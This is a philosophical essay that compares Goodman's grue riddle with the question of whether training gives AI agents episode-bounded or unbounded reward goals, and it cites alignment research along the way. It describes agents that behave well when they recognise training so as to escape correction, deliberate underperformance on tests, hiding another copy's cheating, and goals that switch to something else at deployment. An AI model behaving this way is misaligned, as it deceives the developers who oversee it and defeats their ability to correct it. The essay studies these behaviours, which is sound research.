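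Suppose that the button case has two training episodes and three later ones, and that a single refusal to press in training would turn the agent into one that always presses. Each refusal gives up 1 point and saves 10, for a gain of 9. An agent that wants reward over all time would gain 9 by refusing immediately, but 27 by pressing twice in training and then refusing three times, so it presses twice. An agent that wants reward only in the current episode also presses twice, so the button no longer distinguishes the two agents.

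Gradient descent makes small adjustments and wouldn't replace the agent's goal after one refusal, so a real model would have less to lose from refusing once. The model would also have less reason to wait if it expected training to continue indefinitely. If the developers could change the robot after each of its five runs, it would never reach B by going to A every time.

The robot also needs to know which run it is in. Suppose that it knows everything else, and goes to B with the same probability *p* in each run. It visits B once if it goes there in the first run, or if it goes there in the second after going to A in the first. If it goes to A in both, it can expect 3*p* visits in the later runs. Its expected number of visits is:

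$$p + (1-p)p + 3p(1-p)^2$$

This is highest when *p* is 5/9, which gives about 1.13 visits. But a robot that follows this policy has about an 80% chance of going to B at least once in training, where the developers will correct it. A robot with a long-term goal can keep that goal out of the record only if it also recognizes when it is in training, or is at least cautious enough to behave as if it always were.

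### Looking for the reason behind the behavior

Once a model knows this much, developers can't simply add more buttons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that training against misbehavior may change only a model's beliefs about which acts earn reward, and not its preferences. They looked for a way to measure how far a model's behavior depends on these beliefs.

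The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a compact way of writing lists in code, and an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured how differently the two copies wrote code, and repeated this at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The copies increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, while the measured preference between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate test, a model from late in the run was much more likely than an early one to keep or break a promise depending on what it believed about the grader.

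This is good evidence that the model had come to act on what it thought would earn reward, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, acknowledges that all the results fit both explanations, though it considers the first more likely for current models. This distinction is close to ours but not identical, because a model that wants reward forever wants it for its own sake and may also give up some of it in later episodes to keep its goal.

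The follow-up suggests changing a different belief, about whether graders can affect the model's ability to achieve its long-term goal. If this changes how hard the model tries to please them, it is probably doing so to gain something later. A model that cares only about this episode's reward should behave the same either way. This is the economists' remedy again, since the belief changes what the model can expect in the future but not its present reward.

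Such beliefs are hard to instil precisely. The team tried to teach the model Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did, but its reasoning showed that it thought the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

Developers could also run what Redwood Research calls "honest tests", in which they give a model control of its own parameters and training process inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it so. A model that wants reward only on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it, while one that wants reward in later episodes has a reason to hold back. But either model might suspect that the developers will step in and train against whatever it does. Training against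 the results may just teach the model not to believe such offers.

A model that is hiding an unbounded goal may also reveal it by accident. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, this is a particular risk for a model whose goal is reward, because it can get reward for other episodes before training ends, for example by covering up cheating by another copy of itself. A model whose goal is to make paperclips has little chance of making many during training, so it has less reason to act early. The post divides its 45% chance of reward-seeking beyond the episode into 20% for models that don't protect their goal from training and 25% for models that do. Adding trade-offs to training should work against the first group but may not affect the second.

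The two goals fit the same record by accident if training offers no choice between reward now and reward later, or if the model doesn't detect the choices it has. Developers can change this by adding a button that offers this choice, with a larger penalty or a longer delay if necessary. The problem becomes about as hard to solve as Goodman's when the model has an unbounded goal, acts to protect it, and can recognize which choices belong to training. The model then presses every button developers add, just as it would with a bounded goal, so the buttons can't distinguish the two goals, just as green emeralds examined before *t* can't distinguish green from grue. The model's behavior even has the form of grue, because it presses the button if the episode is part of training and refrains otherwise.

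But grue agrees with green before *t* by definition, whereas this model behaves like one with a bounded goal only as long as it recognizes every test. If it ever mistakes a training episode for a later one and leaves the button alone, the record will contain evidence for one hypothesis and against the other. No emerald examined before *t* could provide such evidence.

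## Which of the two goals is the gerrymandered one?

The bounded goal's end point makes it look *gerrymandered*, meaning that it fits the data but draws a boundary in a seemingly arbitrary place. Goodman argued, though, that grue looks this way only to people who start with words like "green", and we can try the same argument on goals.

### If grue came first

*The New Riddle of Induction*, the chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in which Goodman introduces grue, gives it a partner. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. Imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say:

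$$\text{green}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{grue}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{bleen}(x)\big)$$

For people whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", green is the predicate whose definition mentions a time. Every emerald they have seen is grue, so they expect the next one to be grue too. If we predict that it will be green, they think we are predicting a sudden change from grue to bleen.

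Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, points out that the symmetry is perfect, since swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns each definition into the other, word for word. Any formal fault in grue is therefore also a fault in green. Norton thinks this symmetry is the only new part of the riddle, because people already knew that a pattern can continue in more than one way. In 1874, for example, Jevons collected number patterns that hold for a while and then break down.

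The parallel for goals starts as it did with stamps and tamps. Suppose a system's basic concept is *e-reward*, which means reward in the current episode. To want reward forever, the system has to want e-reward in this episode, whatever will count as e-reward once the next episode begins, and so on. A coding agent with 999 episodes left after this one needs a list of a thousand items. For this system, the unbounded goal looks patched together.

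E-reward is also a less peculiar starting point than grue, since Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats wanting E-reward as the classic form of reward-seeking. For a system that starts from single actions, even one episode is a list of actions, forty of them if the coding agent takes forty steps.

But the parallel isn't exact. People who speak of grue and bleen can define green because their two words, together with the time of examination, are enough to determine whether a thing is green or blue. E-reward leaves information out. It is more like the predicate "examined before *t* and green", which is false of every emerald that nobody examines before *t*, whatever its colour, and so can't be used to separate the green emeralds from the blue ones after *t*. Similarly, the amount of reward in this episode doesn't determine the amount in the next, so the system needs a concept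 of reward in other episodes before it can write its list.

The parallel with grue is exact only if the goal reverses at the episode boundary. We can define a *rewalty* as a reward in the current episode or a penalty in a later one, and a *penard* as a penalty in the current episode or a reward in a later one. A reward is then a rewalty in the current episode or a penard in a later one, just as green is grue before *t* and bleen after. But an agent that wanted rewalties would want later episodes to go badly, so it would give up 1 point now to make the next episode 10 points worse, and count this as a gain of 9. An agent with the bounded goal would refuse, because it would lose a point and get nothing it wants.

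Norton also argues that if two descriptions mirror each other completely and no fact outside them tells them apart, they probably describe the same state of affairs. For example, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere doesn't change how any planet moves, because only differences in potential matter. The bounded and unbounded goals are like this as long as episodes are independent, since every act's value under one goal then differs from its value under the other by the same constant. But once an act can affect a later episode, the difference is no longer constant, and one agent presses the button while the other refrains, so the two goals are different. The list of a thousand e-rewards, however, is just another description of the goal of reward forever.

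According to Norton, outside facts break the symmetry between green and grue in ordinary cases. Gems of the same type generally have the same colour, but they don't generally share properties like grue. Norton imagines emeralds carved into left and right hands, and calls an emerald *reft-handed* if someone examines it before *t* and it is right-handed, or if nobody does and it is left-handed. A glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits them all, whenever anyone finds them, but it doesn't fit all the reft-handed ones. To decide which goal is gerrymandered, we need a similar outside fact that distinguishes the two goals.

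### Does the goal name a time?

Rudolf Carnap replied to Goodman in 1947 that good predicates are *purely qualitative*, meaning they mention no particular time, place or thing. He tentatively suggested that all purely qualitative predicates are projectible, that predicates that only pick out positions are not, and that mixed ones need more study. Grue is mixed because it combines two colours with a time. Plate's *Qualitative Properties and Relations* gives a modern version of the test, on which a property is purely qualitative if it doesn't involve any particular.

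Goodman thought nobody could apply this test without first deciding which predicates were good. Banning sentences that contain a date isn't enough, because "all emeralds are grue" doesn't contain one. Banning every sentence equivalent to one with a date or a place name goes too far, since "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". Carnap therefore has to look at what a predicate means, but for someone who grew up with "grue", the meaning of "green" involves a time. The philosopher Fraser MacBride argues that Carnap's first response to grue relied on a metaphysics, although Carnap is better known for opposing metaphysics.

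Even if we accept the test, whether a goal passes depends on how it specifies its end point. "Reward until midnight on 1 June" has a *dated cut-off*. It names a particular midnight, so it fails for the same reason as grue. "Reward until this episode ends" has an *indexed cut-off*, which depends on the agent's situation, so the same wording applies in episode 3 and in episode 300.

One could object that "this episode" also picks out something particular. In episode 300, the agent wants reward in episode 300 and no other. But it doesn't need to know the number. In every episode, it wants the rewards that fall in the same episode as its choice, and "in the same episode as" is a relation that involves no particular time. We can make this precise by writing *w*(*i*, *j*) for the weight that an agent acting in episode *i* gives to reward in episode *j*, where *j* is at least *i*:

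$$w_{\text{bounded}}(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i \\ 0 & \text{if } j > i \end{cases} \qquad w_{\text{unbounded}}(i,j) = 1 \qquad w_{\text{dated}}(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \le D \\ 0 & \text{if } j > D \end{cases}$$

The weights for the bounded and unbounded goals depend only on how far apart *i* and *j* are, so they stay the same if we move everything a hundred episodes later. The weights for the dated goal depend on whether *j* comes after the fixed episode *D*. If *D* is 500, an agent in episode 499 cares about two episodes, an agent in episode 500 cares about one, and an agent in episode 501 cares about none. Carnap's reply therefore works against a dated cut-off but not against an indexed one.

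But passing the test doesn't prove that a predicate is projectible. Speaks defines grue by whether someone has observed the thing "before now", which is an indexed cut-off. Warren (2021) leaves out time and calls an emerald grue if it is green and observed or blue and unobserved. This definition contains no date for Carnap to object to, but we still don't expect the unobserved emeralds to be blue.

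Warren describes a popular strategy for separating green from grue, which is to ask what would have been true if nobody had observed a green emerald. It would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. For the bounded goal, the result of this test depends on whether the agent's choice moves along with the reward. If only a point of reward had arrived an episode later, it would still have been reward but the agent would not have wanted it, which seems to count against the bounded goal. If the choice had also come an episode later, the point would have mattered as much as before. Under the dated goal, a point is worthless if both it and the choice move past 1 June.

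An indexed cut-off can also recur. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman warned that no pattern could ever repeat if our evidence had to include every observed detail, such as the unique date of each toss of a ball. A system that learns from many episodes has to ignore some of the differences between them. By its thousandth episode, it has been through 999 episode endings, but if training finishes in May, it has not yet reached a cut-off date of 1 June.

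An indexed goal may still reach far into the future if the index refers to the work and not to the time. "Reward for this episode" has no end point, unlike "reward until this episode ends." In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a model that cares about its reward for a particular piece of work, and so wants to ensure that nobody ever edits that number in the database. This would give it a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely. Carlsmith treats this goal as closely related to wanting reward on the episode, but distinct from it, and warns that developers could encourage it by going back to edit old rewards.

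### Does the agent have to know the time?

Another reply to Goodman concerns what people need to know to use a predicate. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed it in 1960, and *What is the New Riddle of Induction?*, an essay on the University of St Andrews website, describes their test. Mr Green and Mr Grue each get two black-and-white pictures of the same patch of grass, one from before *t* and one from after. Mr Green has to paint the grass green, so he uses green paint on both. Mr Grue has to paint it grue, which supposedly means green in the earlier picture and blue in the later one. He can't do this unless someone tells him which picture is which.

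Joseph Ullian replied in 1961 that the test is unfair because nobody gave Mr Grue any grue paint. With it, he could paint both pictures without a calendar, and Mr Green would have to ask for the date instead. The St Andrews essay answers that Mr Grue couldn't recognize the paint, because paint that looks green might be grue or bleen, depending on the time.

*An Unnoticed Flaw in Barker and Achinstein's Solution to Goodman's New Riddle* (Cambridge University Press, published online in 2022) raises a more basic problem. It argues that Barker and Achinstein misread the definition of grue, which doesn't require anything to change colour. If taking a photograph counts as examining the grass, someone examined this patch before *t*, so it is grue only if it is green. It is still grue if it is green in the later picture, so Mr Grue can paint both pictures green.

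Simon Blackburn's version avoids this mistake by using different objects. Suppose someone gives us a tray of green emeralds after *t*. We can see that they are green, but to pick out the grue ones, we have to know which ones somebody examined before *t*. Blackburn adds that this would be true even of people with extrasensory perception. They might look at an emerald and sense that it was grue, but only by somehow sensing when someone first examined it.

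This reply works against a dated cut-off if the system can't find out the date, and many training environments don't supply it. As Carlsmith notes, a model may measure time in simulated steps, in tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), or in passes through its network. Training can pause and restart, and a simulation can run at different speeds. A model can learn to finish each task within a hundred clicks without learning anything about 1 June. But an assistant with access to a calendar knows the date, so in that case the reply shows only that the dated goal uses an additional piece of information.

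The indexed cut-off doesn't require a date, but it does require the agent to know which rewards belong to the current episode. Suppose we describe two offers to an agent. Each brings 5 points for the same effort, but one brings them before the episode ends and the other brings them afterwards. If we don't say which is which, an agent that wants reward forever can still value both, while an agent with the bounded goal can't tell which one has value to it. This is a milder version of Mr Grue's difficulty, and the agent can often overcome it by observing that a game has ended, the environment has reset or the step counter has reached its limit.

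The unbounded goal depends on other information. To pursue it well, an agent needs to know whether there will be more episodes and how its actions will affect them, which an agent with the bounded goal can ignore. So neither goal clearly requires an agent to know less.

Training also has a counterpart to Ullian's grue paint. The paint isn't a real product, but the return that multiplies each update is calculated one episode at a time. In this calculation, developers measure e-reward directly and would have to add up many measurements to get reward forever. So we can't assume that "reward" is basic and "reward in this episode" is constructed from it. But this doesn't settle which concept the network uses, because the return determines how the parameters change and the network may never receive it as an input.

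### Where the comparison breaks down

The grue hypothesis predicts blue emeralds after *t*, but the bounded goal has nothing that corresponds to blue. An agent with this goal gives later rewards no weight, rather than wanting them to be low. In this respect, the goal resembles a weaker claim, "emeralds examined before *t* are green", which follows from both the green hypothesis and the grue one. The weaker claim isn't puzzling, because at time *t* it only repeats the evidence, whereas on Goodman's account an observation confirms a hypothesis only if it makes other instances of it more credible.

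The weaker claim is compatible with any colour for the remaining emeralds, but the bounded goal does determine how the agent treats later rewards. An agent with this goal ignores them, so it presses the button for 1 point now whether it loses 10 points in the next episode or 1,000. The goal also applies to new episodes, because an agent that has always pursued the current episode's reward continues to do so in the next one. The dated goal "reward until midnight on 1 June" is closer to the weaker claim, because it gives the agent nothing to pursue afterwards.

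Goodman also asked a different question from the one developers face. He wanted to know which patterns we are justified in extending, while they want to know which goal training will produce, and a learning process can have a bias that nobody could justify. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that developers rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it would have done so even if everyone had agreed that "get the coin" was the better generalization.

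Goodman would not have drawn such a sharp line between justifying an inference and describing how people make it. For Goodman, we justify rules and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, similarly says that Goodman wanted to codify the acceptable inferences, not to justify why they are acceptable. This brings the riddle closer to the developers' question, since the answer to each is a description. But Goodman was describing people, who can consider a strange inference and refuse to accept it, and a gradient update has no step where this happens.

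Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, doubts that the fault lies in the predicate and holds that all predicates are equal for induction. If so, showing that a goal is gerrymandered wouldn't be enough to rule it out, even for people.

A goal also differs from a prediction in that later events cannot refute it. Suppose an agent with the bounded goal presses the button and then sees its next episode start with a loss of 10 points. It has learned something about the button, but this gives it no reason to want anything different. Training may select against a goal that leads to low reward, but this doesn't refute the goal, and it stops when the updates stop.

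This limits how much Norton's answer can help. Facts about gems favour green over grue because the two hypotheses are about gems. The facts that could favour one goal over the other are about the learner, such as which consequences affect its updates and what it can tell from its inputs about where an episode ends. So calling a goal gerrymandered can mean at most that this learner is unlikely to arrive at it, not that the goal is likely to be false.

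### Reward until deployment, then paperclips

Some goals do change at a boundary in the way that grue does. Say a *rewardclip* is a unit of reward before developers deploy a system and a paperclip afterwards. A system that always pursues rewardclips will seek reward throughout training and then start making paperclips. We can define its partner, the *paperward*, as a paperclip before deployment and a unit of reward afterwards. A unit of reward is then a rewardclip before deployment and a paperward afterwards, so the rewardclip goal has the full symmetry that the bounded goal lacks.

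Goodman used a similar trick with the word *emerose*, which applies to emeralds examined before *t* and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, which seems to support the prediction that the roses will be blue. With a suitable word, we can make the same evidence support any prediction about anything. Likewise, we could replace the paperclips with stamps or gold coins, and the new goal would fit the training record just as well.

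Suppose that before deployment the system cares only about reward in the current episode. It then presses every button that developers add to training, for the same reason as a system with the bounded goal, and it isn't hiding anything. The robot on the grid, by contrast, wanted to reach corner B all along and went to corner A only to avoid correction. A system might also want, during training, many paperclips to exist after deployment. It could then sacrifice reward to protect that outcome, so the record might contain evidence of its goal, which makes it less like grue than a system whose interest in paperclips begins at deployment.

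The switching goal passes Carnap's test if "deployment" means any situation in which the work goes to users and not to a grader, because "until deployment" then doesn't name a date. Barker and Achinstein's point is more useful here, because the system can switch only if something in its input distinguishes deployment from training.

| | Where the boundary lies | What comes after it | Does the evidence include the boundary? |
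|---|---|---|---|
| Grue | At time *t* | Blue | No |
| Reward until midnight on 1 June | At a fixed date | Indifference | Not if training ends before then |
| Reward until deployment, then paperclips | At deployment | A different goal | Not if training ends before then |
| Reward until this episode ends | At the end of every episode | Indifference | Yes, many times |

Of these goals, the one that switches at deployment is the most like grue, and the bounded goal is the least like it. If developers keep training the system after deployment, as Carlsmith generally assumes, they can test the switching goal too, because the reward will fall when the system starts making paperclips. Until then, the record supports a goal of making paperclips no more than one of making stamps or getting more reward.

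## What follows if the predicates with the longest record of use are projected?

People had long used "green" to make predictions, but nobody had used "grue" before Goodman invented the word. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman based a solution to the riddle on this difference. A predicate's *entrenchment* depends on how often people have projected it, that is, inferred something about cases they hadn't checked from cases where it held.

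Goodman thought that rival solutions also relied on habit. In a 1960 reply to Barker and Achinstein, he pointed out that an artist could use black and white cross-hatching to represent grue, and then a single picture would represent it at any date. If we object that people don't normally represent colours like that, we are appealing to custom, and we might as well appeal directly to the custom of saying "green".

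### How one hypothesis overrides another

Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses such as "all emeralds are green". A hypothesis is a candidate if it is *supported* (it has positive instances), *unviolated* (it has no counterexamples) and *unexhausted* (some cases are still unchecked). If two candidates conflict, one *overrides* the other if its predicate is much better entrenched in one position and at least as well entrenched in the other.

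The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three possible results. A candidate is *projectible* if better entrenched hypotheses override everything that conflicts with it. A hypothesis is *unprojectible* if it fails one of the first three tests or if another hypothesis overrides it. If two conflicting candidates remain and nothing overrides either, both are *nonprojectible*, and we can't use the rules to decide what to expect.

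"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both candidates, because the gemologist's stones support both and violate neither, and there are more emeralds to find. They conflict, and since both are about emeralds, the choice between them depends on how long "green" and "grue" have been in use. "Green" has a far longer record, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one. But if a miner digs up a blue emerald after *t*, the green hypothesis is violated and is no longer a candidate, however entrenched "green" is.

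A predicate's record of use belongs to the class of things it picks out, not to the word. When French speakers make predictions about things that are *vert*, they add to the entrenchment of "green", and a new synonym for "green" would be well entrenched from its first day. "Grue" doesn't share this record because it picks out a different class, even though the two classes contain the same emeralds up to *t*.

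A predicate *earns* entrenchment through actual use, but a new predicate can also *inherit* it from a parent, which is a predicate that applies to the new predicate's class as a whole. Suppose nobody has made a prediction about the marbles in a particular bag, but people have made many predictions about bagfuls of marbles. "Bagful" applies to these marbles taken together, so "marble in this bag" inherits some entrenchment from it. Inheritance only decides between predicates whose own records are about equally short, so it can't make a new predicate outrank "green".

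### Applying the rules to goals

Goodman wrote these rules for people's hypotheses, so we have to adapt them to learned goals. We can call a goal supported if pursuing it led to rewarded choices in training, and violated if pursuing it lost reward that another choice would have brought. A goal is unexhausted as long as the system has more choices to make.

If training includes the button that costs 10 points in the next episode, an agent that openly pursues the unbounded goal loses reward by not pressing it. This counts as a violation of the goal, so its entrenchment doesn't matter. For Goodman one violation rules out a hypothesis, but under gradient descent it only weakens a goal. If episodes are independent, both goals are candidates. They still conflict over later choices, such as whether to leave a note for future episodes, so we have to compare their records of past use. Goodman based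 those records on the predictions of a community of speakers, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent is for a neural network.

### Human language as the record

One way to compare goals that have an end with open-ended goals is to count how often people have used each kind. A language model learns from text that is full of goals with an end, such as winning the game or finishing by Friday, but open-ended goals, such as staying healthy or making money, are just as familiar.

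"Friday" refers to a different day each week, so the long record of "finish by Friday" belongs to indexed cut-offs, not dated ones. "Reward until midnight on 1 June 2027" names a single moment that hardly anyone has used as a cut-off. The dated goal can inherit some support from the general practice of setting deadlines, but too little to match an aim that people have pursued for centuries, so we should expect that older aim to be projected instead.

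The indexed cut-off is harder to assess because Goodman counts classes, and "this game" picks out a different class of moves each time someone plays. Counted this way, "reward in episode 300" has no record before episode 300. We could instead count the relation "in the same game as", which stays the same across games and has a very long record. Goodman's rules don't specify which to count. If we count the relation, the bounded and unbounded goals are both well entrenched, and unless one has a much longer record than the other, both are nonprojectible.

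When the goal is reward, the record of use might favour the bounded goal. People often care about their score in one game or exam, and seldom about the sum of every score they will ever get. But money is also a kind of reward, and people try to accumulate it over many years. The record therefore doesn't settle the original question of whether a network treats reward more like a score or more like money.

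A phrase's familiarity may also be a poor guide to whether a network will extend it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested this with biological terms and their identifiers. After *fine-tuning*, a later and narrower round of training, a language model supplied the right identifier for 5.8% of 379 terms absent from the fine-tuning data. It succeeded more often with identifiers that are common in the biomedical literature. But *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) found that frequency made no detectable difference to how well a model detected metaphors with verbs absent from its fine-tuning data, though among verbs in that data, the model did better on common ones.

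*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found, across 1,270 measures, that when models acquire concepts such as "active voice" and "provide context" is unrelated to how often the words for the concept appear in the training text. This might not have surprised Goodman, since entrenchment depends on projection and people can mention a predicate without projecting it, as in "Finish by Friday", which is usually an instruction rather than a prediction.

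### Earlier updates as the record

An agent that learns a game from scratch may never encounter human language, so its only record of use comes from its own training. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to something, such as the number of moves left. A feature builds up a record as training updates reinforce it and the network reuses it. For a language model, this record includes some of the record of human language use, because the model learns to predict human text through a long series of updates.

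If training ends in May, no update has reinforced a feature that turns off the pursuit of reward on 1 June. A goal of pursuing reward only until that date therefore has no record of use, and the model should learn a goal without the date instead.

In a long game, updates reinforce features that track how much of the game is left, because good players move differently near the end. This gives the network part of what it needs for the bounded goal. But an agent can know when the game ends and still care about what happens afterwards. If episodes are independent, updates have reinforced the pursuit of reward many times, but this record doesn't favour either horizon.

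Entrenchment has the same problem in Goodman's original case. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that someone has been following one rule rather than another that would have given the same answers so far. We can ask the same about colour words. Every example people used to teach "green" before *t* was also grue, so how do we know they were projecting green? Goodman needs to know which class they meant before he can count their projections.

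We could try to settle this for a network by testing its features in situations that training never included. But we would then be observing how the network generalizes, and would no longer need its record to predict that.

The record is more useful if training changes over time. Suppose developers include many buttons in the first month and none in the second, when all episodes are independent. The first month reinforces whatever makes the agent ignore later reward. Nothing in the second month distinguishes the two goals, but the agent starts it with features that were useful in the first, so entrenchment predicts that it will keep the bounded goal. If the first month instead rewarded plans that reached across episodes, entrenchment predicts the unbounded goal, even though the second month is the same.

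| Goal | Human language as the record | Earlier updates as the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dated cut-off | Loses, because people rarely project any one date | Loses if training ends before the date |
| Indexed cut-off | Well entrenched if we count "in the same game as" | Favoured if earlier training penalized sacrifices for later episodes |
| Unbounded | Well entrenched | Favoured if earlier training rewarded such sacrifices |
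| Bounded or unbounded? | No clear answer | No answer if episodes were always independent |

### Does later training reuse old features?

These predictions depend on networks reusing what they have already learned. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try something else, which researchers call backtracking. Ward and colleagues recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a model without reasoning training, on text from just before a reasoning model backtracked, and extracted a pattern from it. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model built from Llama made that model backtrack more, but adding it to Llama itself had no such effect.

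The fine-tuning had apparently given an old feature a new use. This only partly supports entrenchment, since a feature with a long record may survive later training but lose its original role. Ward and colleagues examined a single reasoning model and describe the result as an existence proof.

An experiment by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, is closer to Goodman's rule. They trained a small model from scratch on invented tasks that each had two acceptable types of answer, such as the last step of a sequence or the first. They taught it to give one type everywhere, then retrained it to give the other type on one task in one subject area. The switch spread further into other subject areas when the model had learned the task well. For a hard task, it also spread further if the second type of answer had been more common in the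 original training data, as we would expect if a longer record makes a pattern easier to extend.

Other work suggests that early learning has a lasting influence. According to *Representation biases* (2025), a network's internal activity tends to favour the features it learns first, and teaching it a harder feature first reduces the advantage of the easier one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites findings that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove than behaviours learned later. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours solutions close to what the model already does. If so, reward training that does not specify a time horizon may tend to preserve the one the model already had.

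But the amount of past use can't be the whole explanation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on the same kinds of statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the initial parameters and the order of the data. They then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines that connect cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on examples that mixed the two regions. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had almost the same error at the end of their original training.

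The models differed in how they represented the map internally. Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to match a good model's internal activity, which raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs left them at about 7%. Similarly, two agents with nearly identical training might end up with different horizons, and we couldn't predict each agent's horizon by counting its updates.

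*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also found that the form of a representation affects generalization. In all 11 language models it tested, new relations generalized better if they were based on relations that a linear calculation could already read from the model's activity. This remained true after controlling for how often the subjects of those relations appeared in the original training text.

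Researchers could measure a feature's history more directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder, which finds a shared set of features in versions of a model saved at different points in training. Turning a feature off in each version shows how much the model relied on it at that point. The study tracked linguistic features, but the same method might show whether and when an agent came to rely on a feature that represents the end of the episode.

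### Is a long record a good reason?

One objection to Goodman is that entrenchment only describes a habit. People have projected "green" for a long time, but this doesn't prove that they were right to. Goodman replied that the rules of deduction are also justified only by their agreement with the inferences we accept, so we shouldn't demand a deeper justification for induction.

Whether or not this reply works, the objection has less force when we only want to predict what a learner will do. We can then test the claim that networks extend what they have used most, and the results on cities count against its simplest version. Those results do fit Goodman's view that chance determined which predicates people first projected and habit then kept them in use. In Yang and Park's experiment, the chance element was the random initial parameters and data order. Other philosophers doubt that people's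 first choices were random, and appeal to an innate sense of similarity or to real kinds in nature.

Another objection is that the rules are unfair to new concepts. When physicists first talked about electrons, the word had no record, yet it proved very useful for prediction. Goodman could answer that a new predicate is disadvantaged only when it conflicts with an established one, and that it can inherit entrenchment from its parent predicates. For the same reason, the concept of an episode could be new to a network but not completely unfamiliar if the network already has concepts such as a game or a work shift.

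But networks sometimes have trouble with new concepts. Yang and Park also trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, so each model formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing comparisons didn't join the maps, and none of the 25 runs generalized properly to the angle task. A network that has always treated episodes separately might have similar difficulty learning to add up reward across them, which would favour the bounded goal. This is speculative, since the experiment was about geography, not goals.

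Entrenchment depends on whose record we count. In a community that had always said "grue", grue would be the better entrenched predicate, and its members would be following Goodman's rules when they expected blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that projectibility is relative to the language people have used. We have less freedom to choose whose record counts for a network, because only its own training shaped its parameters, but networks differ in their training. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* found that one family of models could apply some concepts from the name alone, while another family needed a definition. A game-playing agent and a language model could therefore learn different horizons from the same final round of training, each by extending the pattern with the longest record in its own past.

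## What follows if only natural kinds can be projected?

Many philosophers think Goodman's appeal to past use gets things backwards, and that "green" has a long record of use because it was a good predicate from the start. They hold that good predicates pick out *natural kinds*, which are groupings that reflect real similarities or shared causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts zinc, a natural grouping, with an arbitrary grouping of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar.

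If training, too, can extend only natural groupings, it can produce the bounded goal only if an episode is a natural unit. Whether an episode is one depends on what makes a grouping natural and on whether we look for that in the world or in the learner.

### Why two grue emeralds may have little in common

In the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones if only one of the grue ones is green. Quine thought that animals are born with a sense of similarity. If we reward an animal for responding to a red circle, it will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without this sense, an animal would find each new thing equally similar to everything it had met before, and it could never form a habit. Quine adds that the sense is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it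 fits the regularities in nature well enough for simple predictions to succeed, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012).

Selection can't fully answer Goodman, though. Before *t*, a creature that expects emeralds to be grue makes the same predictions as one that expects them to be green, so it survives just as often. Selection can explain why creatures don't connect their colour vision to a calendar, since the connection would use resources and bring no benefit.

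A neural network also starts with a standard of similarity. Its design and initial parameters determine which situations produce similar activity inside it, and so how far an update in one situation changes its behavior in another. Suppose an update strengthens the network's pursuit of a point that arrives on the last move of a game. The effect on its pursuit of a point on the first move of the next game depends on how similar the network's internal activity is in the two situations. This similarity is a matter of degree, as Quine would have expected. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine holds that relative similarity is objective and natural kinds are not.

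Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, looks for naturalness in the world instead. He counts every class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. A small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being green is much less natural than having a certain electric charge, but much more natural than being grue, because grue things needn't resemble each other.

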